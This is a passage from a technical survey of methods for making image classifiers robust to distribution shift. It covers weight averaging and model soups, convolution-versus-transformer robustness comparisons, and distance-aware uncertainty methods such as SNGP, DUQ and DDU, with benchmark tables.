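The variance and covariance terms are the same as for an ensemble with correlated members. Neither averaging weights nor averaging predictions can reduce the bias. Under covariate shift, variance tends to be large because the training data hardly constrain the predictions on new inputs, so averaging helps. Ramé and colleagues prove the link between covariate shift and variance only for very wide networks. If a spurious correlation reverses, however, all the networks share the same bias and make the same mistake. Weight averaging therefore failed on ColoredMNIST, a set of digits whose colour predicts the label in training but misleads at test time.

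### Interpolating between the pretrained and fine-tuned network

The simplest method averages only two networks, and one of them already exists. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tune a model such as CLIP once and then use the weights

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where θ₀ is the pretrained model and θ₁ the fine-tuned one. They call this WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. The table shows its accuracy for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied scenes.

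| Test set | Pretrained, zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet and lowered it by about 5 on the shifted sets. The interpolated network did better than the two networks it was interpolated from on all six test sets. On six further shifts, including satellite images from new regions and video frames, it scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than the fine-tuned network and lost at most 0.3 points in distribution.

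If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the output is linear in the weights that change, so WiSE-FT is exactly an ensemble that averages the raw scores of the pretrained and fine-tuned models. In this case, Wortsman and colleagues found that the pretrained model was more confident under distribution shift and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet. The average therefore tended to agree with the model better suited to the input.

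WiSE-FT takes one fine-tuning run and 1× inference compute, and trying another α needs no more training. It also makes the choice of fine-tuning settings less important. Two learning rates that differed tenfold gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points, but their accuracies under shift differed by up to 8 points, so ID validation was not a reliable way to choose between them. None of the settings that Wortsman and colleagues varied, including a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights, did better than interpolation.

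This method requires a pretrained network that can already do the task, as CLIP can. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) also found that the halfway point, α = 0.5, was no longer close to the best value for networks trained with its fine-tuning method, and suggested that their weights may have left the pretrained model's basin.

### Averaging along one training run

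Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018, averages K sets of weights from a single run:

θ_SWA = (1/K) Σₖ θ(tₖ).

The learning rate stays constant or moves in cycles, so the network keeps moving around the basin instead of settling. Lion and colleagues say that the individual sets of weights often lie near the edge of the basin, with their average closer to the centre. The method needs one training run, one extra copy of the weights to hold the running average, and the same inference compute as a single network.

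SWAD, a later version by Cha and colleagues, averages weights taken at much shorter intervals during training and uses the validation loss to exclude weights that have overfitted. This adds three hyperparameters that need tuning for each dataset. A simpler version, moving average, averages the weights from every training step from the hundredth onward and needs no tuning.

In the DomainBed results collected by Ramé and colleagues, ERM had an average OOD accuracy of 63.3% on five datasets of real images, the moving average 66.5% and SWAD 66.9%. A deep ensemble of six networks scored 66.8%. On this benchmark, a method that adds almost no compute to a training run matched an ensemble that takes six times the compute for both training and inference. All these networks started from ImageNet pretraining, so the result may not hold for networks trained from scratch.

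Cha and colleagues attribute SWAD's success to flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely affect it. Ramé and colleagues object that sharpness-aware training, which looks for flat regions directly, does worse on OOD data. They argue that SWAD's similarity to ensembling better explains its success.

### Averaging many fine-tuned networks

A search for good hyperparameters normally ends with one network in use and the rest thrown away. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, average them instead:

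θ_S = (1/|S|) Σ θᵢ, summed over the networks i in a chosen set S.

A uniform soup includes every network. A greedy soup selects them as follows:

1. Sort the networks by accuracy on held-back ID data, and start with the best.
2. Add the next network to the average.
3. Keep it if the average's validation accuracy does not fall, and remove it otherwise.
4. Repeat for the remaining networks.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a small CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times, each time with random settings. The five shifted test sets are the same as for WiSE-FT. The ensembles average the models' raw output scores.

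| Method | ImageNet | Mean of the shifted sets | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% | 1× |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% | 1× |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% | 1× |
| Ensemble of all networks | 81.19% | 50.77% | 72× |
| Greedily chosen ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% | up to 72× |

Under shift, the soups did as well as ensembles of the same networks or better, but the ensembles were slightly more accurate on ImageNet. Averaging helped less with a much larger vision transformer pretrained on three billion images. A greedy soup reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet and 85.02% under shift, compared with 90.78% and 84.68% for the best single network.

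The soup needs 72 fine-tuning runs, but no additional ones for someone who was going to run the search anyway. Very high learning rates can move networks out of the shared basin, and ensembles then do better than soups. Like a distilled student, a soup is a single network, so it has no members whose disagreement could be used to detect OOD inputs.

Ramé and colleagues developed a similar method, diverse weight averaging (DiWA), for DomainBed. It averages networks from separate runs with different learning rates, weight decay, dropout and data order. The runs must start from the same weights, and their settings must stay within mild ranges, because with extreme settings the average can do worse than the individual networks. An optional first stage trains only the output layer, so that all runs start from the same reasonable classifier.

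| Method | Inference compute | Accuracy, random first classifier | Accuracy, trained first classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, best of 20 runs | 1× | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Moving average along one run, best of 20 | 1× | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 runs | 20× | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| DiWA, uniform average of 20 runs | 1× | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| DiWA, uniform average of 60 runs | 1× | 67.1% | 68.0% |

With the trained classifier, averaging along one run gained 1.5 points over ERM, and averaging 60 runs added another 0.9, for a total gain of 2.4 points. ERM also used 20 runs here to find its settings, so DiWA with 20 runs takes no more training than the ERM baseline.

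DiWA can also combine networks trained with different regularisers. On the art images of one dataset, a single ERM network scored 62.9%, and averaging the weights of 20 ERM networks raised this to 67.3%. Averaging the weights of networks trained with three different objectives gave 68.4%.

### How much of an ensemble's benefit one basin holds

Weight averaging loses the diversity that comes from different basins. To measure the effect of this loss, Lion and colleagues trained networks from scratch and built ensembles whose five members all lay in one basin. They averaged the members' predictions rather than their weights, to isolate the effect of sharing a basin.

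One kind of ensemble used networks saved at intervals from a long run with a constant final learning rate. Another used five networks that shared their first 10 to 40 epochs of training and then continued separately with different data orders. The total amount of training was about the same as for a deep ensemble of five networks.

| ResNet-20, predictions averaged over five members | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
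|---|---|---|---|
| Average single network | 93.0% | 73.4% | 55.4% |
| One basin, saved along one run | 94.0% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| One basin, branched runs | 94.2% | 75.9% | 59.8% |
| One basin, branched runs with distillation | 94.5% | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| Deep ensemble, different basins | 94.4% | 78.2% | 62.9% |

The branched runs achieved about 80% of the deep ensemble's improvement on CIFAR-10, but only 50–60% on the two harder datasets. In the fourth row, each branched network also learned to match one member of an existing deep ensemble. This closed most of the gap to the deep ensemble while keeping the networks linearly connected. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, ensembles of these networks were about as robust as deep ensembles.

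Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin can contain a strong ensemble, but that such an ensemble is hard to find without information from other basins. Distillation does not seem to have made averaging more effective. On CIFAR-100, it raised the members' mean accuracy from 73.5% to 75.3%, but the gain from averaging them stayed at a little over 2 points. The procedure also saves no computation, because it requires training a deep ensemble first. For vision transformers trained from scratch, a gap remained even with distillation.

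### Reweighting the update of a single network

MonoSoup tries to obtain the benefit of a soup from one fine-tuned network. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, start from the change that fine-tuning made to each layer, W = W_fine-tuned − W_pretrained. For each layer, the method has four steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, which writes the change as a sum of simple components ordered by size.
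2. Put the largest k components in W_high and the rest in W_low. The cut-off k is exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), rounded to a whole number, with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σⱼσⱼ. It is larger when the change is spread over many components.
3. Compute ρ = (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)² and c = ‖W_low‖/‖W‖, and set λ_low = ρ + (1 − ρ)c and λ_high = 1 − λ_low.
4. Replace the layer's weights with W_pretrained + λ_high W_high + λ_low W_low.

If ρ = 0.04 and c = 0.3, for example, λ_low is 0.33 and λ_high is 0.67. Shrinking both parts of the update moves the weights towards their pretrained values, so MonoSoup resembles WiSE-FT with a separate α for each part of each layer. Simply deleting the small components lowered accuracy on ImageNet both in and out of distribution, even when the remaining components held 95% of the squared size of the update.

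In the next table, the starting network is the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy among 70 of the fine-tuned CLIP models from *Model soups*. The fixed cut-off keeps enough components in W_high to account for 80% of the squared size of the update.

| Method | Fine-tuned networks used | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network | 1 | 80.4% | 48.0% |
| MonoSoup, automatic cut-off | 1 | 80.3% | 48.9% |
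| MonoSoup, fixed cut-off | 1 | 80.0% | 49.95% |
| WiSE-FT, α chosen on the shifted sets | 1 | 78.7% | 49.1% |
| Greedy soup | up to 70 | 81.0% | 50.7% |
| Uniform soup | 70 | 79.9% | 51.4% |

MonoSoup recovered part of the soups' OOD advantage from this network. With the fixed cut-off, it reached 51.6% from another network, the one with the best OOD accuracy of the 70, but finding that network requires training all 70 and testing them on labelled OOD images. In a second comparison, which fine-tuned CLIP from its zero-shot classifier, MonoSoup raised OOD accuracy from 46.7% to 53.1%. A uniform soup of 48 networks reached 52.0%, but was 0.8 points more accurate than MonoSoup on ImageNet. WiSE-FT reached 52.5%, so simple interpolation achieved most of MonoSoup's OOD gain here too.

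MonoSoup raised the scores of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model fine-tuned on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, by 0.7 to 1.9 points on three harder mathematics tests. It did about as well as merging two fine-tuned models, or slightly better, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not compare it with a large soup. They also took a version fine-tuned only on English mathematics and tested it in seven other languages, which is a clearer distribution shift. Average accuracy in those languages was 30.7% before fine-tuning, 29.1% after, and 31.8% with MonoSoup.

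MonoSoup took 83 seconds on one graphics processor to edit a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with an estimated 240 processor-hours to train ten networks for a soup. The paper reports this as a speedup of about 10,000 times, but that figure excludes the fine-tuning run that MonoSoup needs. That run takes about 24 processor-hours by the same estimate, so MonoSoup reduces the total computation roughly tenfold.

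### Merging with fewer networks or more data

Model Stock, which Jang and colleagues introduced in 2024, merges two fine-tuned networks. In each layer, it averages their updates to the pretrained weights and multiplies the result by 2 cos φ/(1 + cos φ), where φ is the angle between the updates. The factor is 1 when the updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case the layer returns to its pretrained weights.

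Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues applied Model Stock to all 2,415 pairs of the 70 CLIP models. Many merged networks did worse than the better of their parents, and the successful pairs tended to have similar updates. This seems to conflict with *Model soups*, where averaging helped more when the updates were closer to perpendicular. However, *Model soups* used a plain average of the weights and compared the merged network with its parents' average accuracy, which is easier to beat than the better parent's accuracy. Differences between networks help only if their weights can still be averaged successfully.

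Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, search for a better mixture of two fine-tuned CLIP models and their pretrained original. They try points on the lines between the pretrained model and the other candidates, and keep those that do best on validation images. With ImageNet validation images, the resulting model averaged 47.5% accuracy on three shifted sets, below Model Stock's 48.9%. The search needed labelled OOD data to beat Model Stock on these sets. With labelled sketches for validation, the average was 51.9%, but ImageNet accuracy was 77.2%, compared with Model Stock's 79.7%.

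Unlabelled images can also help. *Self-Soupervision* (Fuller, Green and Shelhamer, 2026) adds a stage of training without labels before fine-tuning and averaging. When this stage used ordinary ImageNet images, a soup of 16 networks scored 32.3% on ImageNet-C and 22.9% on LAION-C. An ensemble of the same networks scored 31.4% and 20.8% with 16 times the inference compute, although it was 1.4 points better on ordinary ImageNet images. When the extra stage used unlabelled images with the same corruptions as the test set, soups reached 35.7% on ImageNet-C and 29.5% on LAION-C. The test images were different from those used in this stage, but this version still requires knowing the shift in advance.

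*On Defining Neural Averaging* (Lee and Ngo, 2025) treats the differences between networks as gradients and passes them to an optimiser such as Adam. An ordinary soup is a special case of this method. The paper reports better OOD accuracy than ordinary soups, without using any data to merge the networks.

Small add-on networks can be averaged without sharing a loss basin. In *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, Roschkowski (2025) trains K adapters, each with one hidden layer, on the output of a frozen model such as CLIP. Placing their hidden units side by side and dividing the output weights by K gives one wider adapter whose output is exactly the average of the K outputs. Roschkowski reports that the wider adapter is more robust to distribution shift than any single adapter. Its computation grows with K, but the frozen model runs only once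 per query.

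## Changes to the architecture

Ensembles and weight averages combine several networks of the same design. Changing the design can also make a network more robust, and leaves only one network to train, store and run. Changes to the backbone, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, are mainly meant to improve accuracy under distribution shift, while changes to the output layer, which turns the features into class probabilities, are mainly meant to help detect unfamiliar inputs.

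### Convolution and self-attention

The ResNets in earlier sections are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. With a 3 × 3 kernel, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs at one position and its eight neighbours, with the same weights at every position, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers.

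A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels each, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. For each patch i, a self-attention layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all vectors of length d. Its output for the patch is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d).

Every patch can therefore use information from every other patch within one layer, and the weights aᵢⱼ depend on the image. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) explains that convolution builds in assumptions about images, such as the importance of nearby pixels. Transformers build in fewer assumptions and outperform ResNets only when pretrained on enough data.

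Networks with similar numbers of parameters can need very different amounts of computation. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) gives the example of two versions of a large vision transformer, both with about 305 million parameters. The version with 16-pixel patches takes about 61 billion operations per image, while the one with 32-pixel patches takes about 15 billion because it has a quarter as many patches to process.

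### Whether attention makes networks more robust

Early studies found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but often compared a large transformer with a small ResNet, or used different training data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared more closely matched models in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*. They trained DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, and a ResNet-50 with 25 million, for 100 passes over ImageNet. They also trained the ResNet with the transformer's recipe, then searched for the recipe that suited it best.

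One of their test sets, Stylized-ImageNet, replaces the textures in photographs with misleading ones but keeps the shapes. For ImageNet-C they report the mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better), which divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results.

| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Stylized-ImageNet |
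|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's attention-like design was the key to its robustness and that training had only subtle effects. But training had a larger role in their results, where the best recipe closed over half of the gap on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet and a third of it on ImageNet-A. The way ImageNet-A's images were selected also puts a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. After 300 passes over the training data, a ResNet-101 twice the size of DeiT-S matched it on ImageNet and came within 1.6 points on ImageNet-A, but was still 3 points worse on ImageNet-C.

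Two further experiments supported the view that architecture affects robustness. A ResNet-50 trained to copy DeiT-S's predictions reached only 5.2% accuracy on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S trained to copy a ResNet-50 reached 10.9%. A hybrid with convolutional lower layers and transformer upper layers was more robust than the ResNet-50 on two test sets, but less robust than DeiT-S. However, a transformer differs from a ResNet in much more than attention, so these results cannot show which part of its design helps.

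### Convolutional networks with parts of a transformer's design

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, tested other parts of the transformer's design by adding them to convolutional networks. They trained every network with DeiT-S's 300-pass recipe and kept the number of operations per image close to DeiT-S's 4.6 billion. They made three changes:

1. Cut the image into separate 16 × 16 patches at the start, as a transformer does, instead of using overlapping convolutions.
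2. Enlarge the kernels from 3 × 3 to as much as 11 × 11, so that each layer covers more of the image.
3. Keep only one activation function and one normalisation layer in each block, instead of three of each. A normalisation layer rescales the features.

Larger kernels are computationally practical only with depthwise convolution, which filters each channel (one feature across all positions) separately instead of combining all the channels. Enlarging the kernels of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 raises its operations from 4.1 to 7.4 billion. In most of the depthwise networks, enlarging them to 13 × 13 added only 0.3 billion.

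The table follows one of the four block designs they tested.

| Network | Operations (billions) | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 4.6 | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Depthwise network | 4.7 | 79.7% | 12.9% | 47.9 | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| With patches | 4.5 | 77.9% | 17.0% | 43.9 | 44.6% | 32.0% |
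| With patches and large kernels | 4.4 | 78.0% | 17.2% | 43.7 | 47.1% | 31.2% |
| With all three changes | 4.4 | 79.2% | 20.2% | 40.9 | 48.7% | 35.2% |
| With large kernels and fewer layers, no patches | 4.9 | 81.4% | 15.8% | 42.9 | 48.3% | 33.8% |

With all three changes, the convolutional network did better than DeiT-S on all four shifted sets without using attention. It scored less than 1 point higher than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet but 9.5 points higher on ImageNet-R, using about 7% more operations. Most of the ImageNet-R gain is therefore effective robustness, which Abe and colleagues did not find in ensembles.

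Patches lowered ordinary accuracy, and the last row shows that networks can get much of the benefit without them. Removing normalisation layers also made training up to 23% faster. However, the choice of which activation function to keep matters a great deal, since keeping the wrong one in this design reduced ImageNet accuracy to about 68%.

The improvement did not extend to ImageNet-A, where the four modified networks scored 11.8–14.0% and DeiT-S scored 19.9%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is because the objects in ImageNet-A are smaller. With images of 320 × 320 pixels, the modified networks scored 19.0–22.3% and DeiT-S scored 23.6%, but images of that size take about twice as much computation.

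Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and starts from 4-pixel patches, provides further evidence that attention alone is not enough for robustness. It was more accurate than DeiT-S on ImageNet, at 81.4%, but its mCE was 48.4, close to that of the unmodified depthwise network. The two transformers scored within a point of each other on the other three shifted sets.

Adding parallel branches during training further improved the robustness of some of the modified networks, reducing mCE from 41.6 to 38.1 in one of the four designs. The branches merge into a single convolution after training, so they add no computation at inference.

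### How far the results carry over

Pinto and colleagues compared the accuracy, calibration and detection of larger networks, all pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet. ConvNeXt is a convolutional family that borrows several design choices from transformers. The last column gives the AUROC for distinguishing ImageNet-O's unknown classes from ImageNet.

| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-R accuracy | ECE | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy | ECE | Detection AUROC |
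|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolution | 196 | 64.6% | 0.030 | 50.1% | 0.103 | 0.891 |
| Swin-L | Attention | 195 | 64.2% | 0.021 | 48.9% | 0.087 | 0.878 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | Convolution | 348 | 66.0% | 0.029 | 52.7% | 0.112 | 0.900 |
| ViT-L/16 | Attention | 304 | 61.5% | 0.031 | 46.0% | 0.107 | 0.906 |

The convolutional networks were slightly more accurate here than the attention-based ones, Swin-L was the best calibrated, and the best networks of each type were nearly equal at detection. An older convolutional network, BiT-R50x1, reached only 0.652 on detection, so comparisons with older designs can make attention look more important than it is.

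Attention did not protect networks against spurious features either. Pinto and colleagues joined each picture of a car or truck to a handwritten digit that predicted the same label, and fine-tuned 13 networks on the pairs. All 13 relied on the digits, the simpler feature. Replacing the digits at random reduced accuracy to 48–53%, about chance for two classes, while replacing the vehicles left it at 96% or more.

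For *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected photographs of ten kinds of object in which only one factor at a time differs from the training images. A ResNet-50 scored 83.9% on familiar images, 76.1% on unusual poses, 65.1% in unusual surroundings and 58.5% on partly hidden objects. They then replaced it with Swin-T and ran each experiment five times. Swin-T did slightly better on familiar images, but the differences between the two models on the shifted images were within the margin of error. This result may not hold for every transformer, since Swin-T did clearly worse than DeiT-S on ImageNet-C.

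An architecture designed for a particular kind of shift had a clearer effect. Zhao and colleagues also tested how well NeMo, a network with an explicit 3D model of each object, estimates the direction an object faces. NeMo was right 56.9% of the time on unusual poses, compared with 45.2% for a ResNet-50-based method. In unusual surroundings, where geometry is less of a problem, the scores were 51.3% and 50.8%.

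The broadest but least controlled survey is *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* (Rahman and Lee, 2023), which tested 58 models and concluded that robustness depends on the training setup as well as the type of model. Rahman and Lee trained fewer than ten of the models themselves and used ready-made weights for the rest, so the models also differ in training data and recipe. Some scores also look like errors. For example, MobileViT scored 78.4% on ImageNet but 0.11% on ImageNet-Sketch, about what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Among the plausible results, the best convolutional network and the best transformer scored within a point of each other on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

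Results still differ among comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers from 2025 and 2026. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested models trained only on ImageNet with pictures of objects broken into fragments. Convolutional networks averaged 32.5% accuracy and transformers 31.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared versions of CLIP trained on the same data, and the transformers were substantially more robust than the ResNets. The transformers were also more accurate on clean images, so their advantage may not be effective robustness.

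The clearest recent result in favour of transformers comes from simulated driving. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a transformer completed 57.2% of drives under unfamiliar conditions, while a convolutional network of the same size completed 40.4%. The transformer took 16.8 milliseconds per decision, about 2.4 times as long as the convolutional network. Feeding it features from large pretrained models raised its success rate to 84.0–88.5%, a bigger gain than came from changing the architecture.

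*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) increased or decreased the redundancy of vision transformers' attention patterns during training and found that effective robustness did not change. The experiment covered a limited range of patterns, but it is further evidence against attributing robustness to attention itself.

### Keeping unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones

A more accurate backbone can still make confident predictions about objects from classes absent from its training data. One cause is feature collapse, in which the network gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same features as a familiar one. For example, a network that distinguishes lemons from limes by colour alone may give a tennis ball the same features as a lemon, and no output layer can then tell them apart.

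To prevent this, the backbone h should roughly preserve distances between inputs:

c₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ c₂‖x − x′‖, with c₁ > 0.

The lower bound keeps the features of different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. A function with both bounds is called bi-Lipschitz.

Spectral normalisation is a cheap way to aim for this in networks with residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm for every layer and shrinks the weights if it exceeds a limit. The estimate comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. If g then stretches distances by at most α < 1, the triangle inequality gives

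(1 − α)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖x − x′‖.

This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With α = 0.5, one layer keeps at least half of the distance between two inputs, but ten layers may keep only a thousandth of it.

### SNGP, DUQ and DDU

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines spectral normalisation with an output layer that becomes less certain far from the training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, first work out what a network should predict there. Let π be the probability that x comes from the training distribution, and K the number of classes. If nothing at all is known about labels outside that distribution, the prediction with the best worst-case Brier score is

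π · p(y|x) + (1 − π)/K.

For example, if a network with ten classes is 90% confident but the input has a 50% chance of being familiar, it should report 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is cautious. It is reasonable for a network trained to recognise trucks to favour "truck" for an unfamiliar pickup truck. The rule can also make a network underconfident under covariate shift.

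SNGP approximates this behaviour with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. The output layer turns the features h into a longer vector φ(h) of cosines with random, fixed frequencies. For inputs with similar features, these vectors point in similar directions, and for inputs with very different features they are almost at right angles. Training and inference work as follows:

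1. Update the backbone and the output weights βₖ of each class k by ordinary gradient descent. The raw score of class k is φ(h)·βₖ.
2. Apply spectral normalisation to the backbone.
3. Update a precision matrix, which records the directions of φ(h) that the training data cover.
4. For a new input, calculate a variance σ² from the inverse of this matrix. It is large if φ(h) points in a direction that the training data rarely cover.
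5. Divide the raw scores by √(1 + λσ²), where λ is a constant, and convert them into probabilities. A large variance moves the probabilities towards 1/K.

According to *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), the computation needed to update the precision matrix grows with the square of the length of φ(h), and calculating the variance adds only a little to inference time.

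Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) instead stores one central point, or centroid, for each class. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) introduced it. For features h(x), a weight matrix W_c and a centroid e_c of length n, the score of class c is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

The constant σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, the setting in the software library *probly* (2026), an average squared difference of 0.01 per coordinate gives a score of 0.61, and an average of 0.04 gives 0.14. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score. Unlike class probabilities, which must add up to 1, DUQ's scores can all be low at once, which marks the input as unfamiliar.

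During training, each centroid follows a moving average of the features of its class. DUQ preserves distances with a gradient penalty, which pushes the norm of the gradient of Σ_c K_c with respect to the input towards 1. The penalty works with any architecture, but the training step must differentiate through a gradient, which takes a lot of compute.

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) leaves the ordinary output layer in place:

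1. Train a classifier with spectral normalisation.
2. Run the training set through it once, and fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class.
3. For a new input, calculate how probable its features are under these Gaussians. A low density marks the input as unfamiliar.
4. Use the spread of the ordinary class probabilities to judge whether a familiar input is ambiguous.

Fitting the Gaussians needs no gradient-based training, but storing them can take a lot of memory. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the full covariance matrices contain 4.2 billion numbers, far more than the network itself. Using shorter feature vectors or sharing one covariance matrix across all classes avoids this problem.

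### Good detection does not imply good calibration

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared these methods with dropout and ensembles of ten networks. DUQ's scores and DDU's densities are not probabilities, so ECE does not apply to them. The researchers used "calibration" more loosely to mean how well the uncertainty separates correct from incorrect predictions under corruption. The table gives this as an AUROC, followed by the AUROC for detecting images from two other datasets after training on CIFAR-10. Times are relative to one ordinary ResNet-50, and the ensemble's times are based on its having ten members.

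| Method | Training time | Inference time | Right or wrong, CIFAR-10-C | Right or wrong, CIFAR-100-C | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1× | 1× | 0.782 | 0.762 | not given | not given |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten passes | 1× | 14× | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Deep ensemble | 10× | 10× | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| SNGP | 2.2× | 1.2× | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
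| DUQ | 3.2× | 1× | 0.773 | did not converge | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| DDU | 2× | 1.4× | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.638 |

Postels and colleagues concluded that such methods detect OOD inputs well but are poorly calibrated under shift. The main exception is SNGP, which recovered about three quarters of the ensemble's advantage over an ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C, and two fifths on CIFAR-100-C, with far less computation. The good detection results came mostly from SNGP and from a method with computationally intensive contrastive pretraining, which reached 0.992 on SVHN.

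DDU's density score is poor at predicting errors because it measures only how unusual an input is. A photograph with an odd colour cast can be easy to label, and an ordinary photograph can be ambiguous. SNGP's uncertainty comes from its class probabilities, so it reflects both unusualness and ambiguity. DDU's users can still predict errors from the ordinary class probabilities and use the density score to detect unusual inputs.

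In a more realistic test, the networks labelled every pixel of simulated driving scenes as the sun set and rain increased. DDU's density had an AUROC of 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, while the ensemble scored 0.863, an ordinary network 0.854 and SNGP 0.853. SNGP therefore lost its advantage over the ordinary network in this test.

The comparison may be unfair to the methods that preserve distances. Postels and colleagues chose the strength of each regulariser by the model's loss on ID validation data. For DUQ, this gave a gradient penalty of zero, which removed the part meant to prevent feature collapse. For SNGP and DDU on CIFAR-10, it gave a spectral limit of 7, too loose for the lower bound on distances to hold. But they also found that stronger distance preservation did not reliably improve detection or calibration. They attribute this to pixel distance being a poor measure of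 how images differ, since moving an object slightly can change thousands of pixels.

Better software may shorten these training times. In principle, spectral normalisation adds about as much work per step as processing one more example, which is under 1% for a batch of 128. The measured doubling in training time probably comes from many small operations that use a graphics processor inefficiently.

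Other researchers obtained much better detection from DDU in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), where it scored 89.6 out of 100 on SVHN, compared with 82.9 for an ensemble. They could not train DUQ to a reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until they replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation. DUQ then scored 88.7, but its score still varied by about 6 points between runs.

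A later approach builds the distance bounds into the network. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) uses such a network as DUQ's backbone, which makes the gradient penalty unnecessary. This guarantees the bounds, but they still apply to distances between raw inputs, so the objection about pixels remains.

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* warns that the reliability of single-pass methods depends on architecture and training choices. It adds that they cannot represent several competing explanations of the data, as an ensemble can when its members confidently predict different classes. Liu and colleagues found that SNGP, a single-pass method, adds to the benefits of deep ensembles when used as their base network.

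## Mixing and augmenting training inputs

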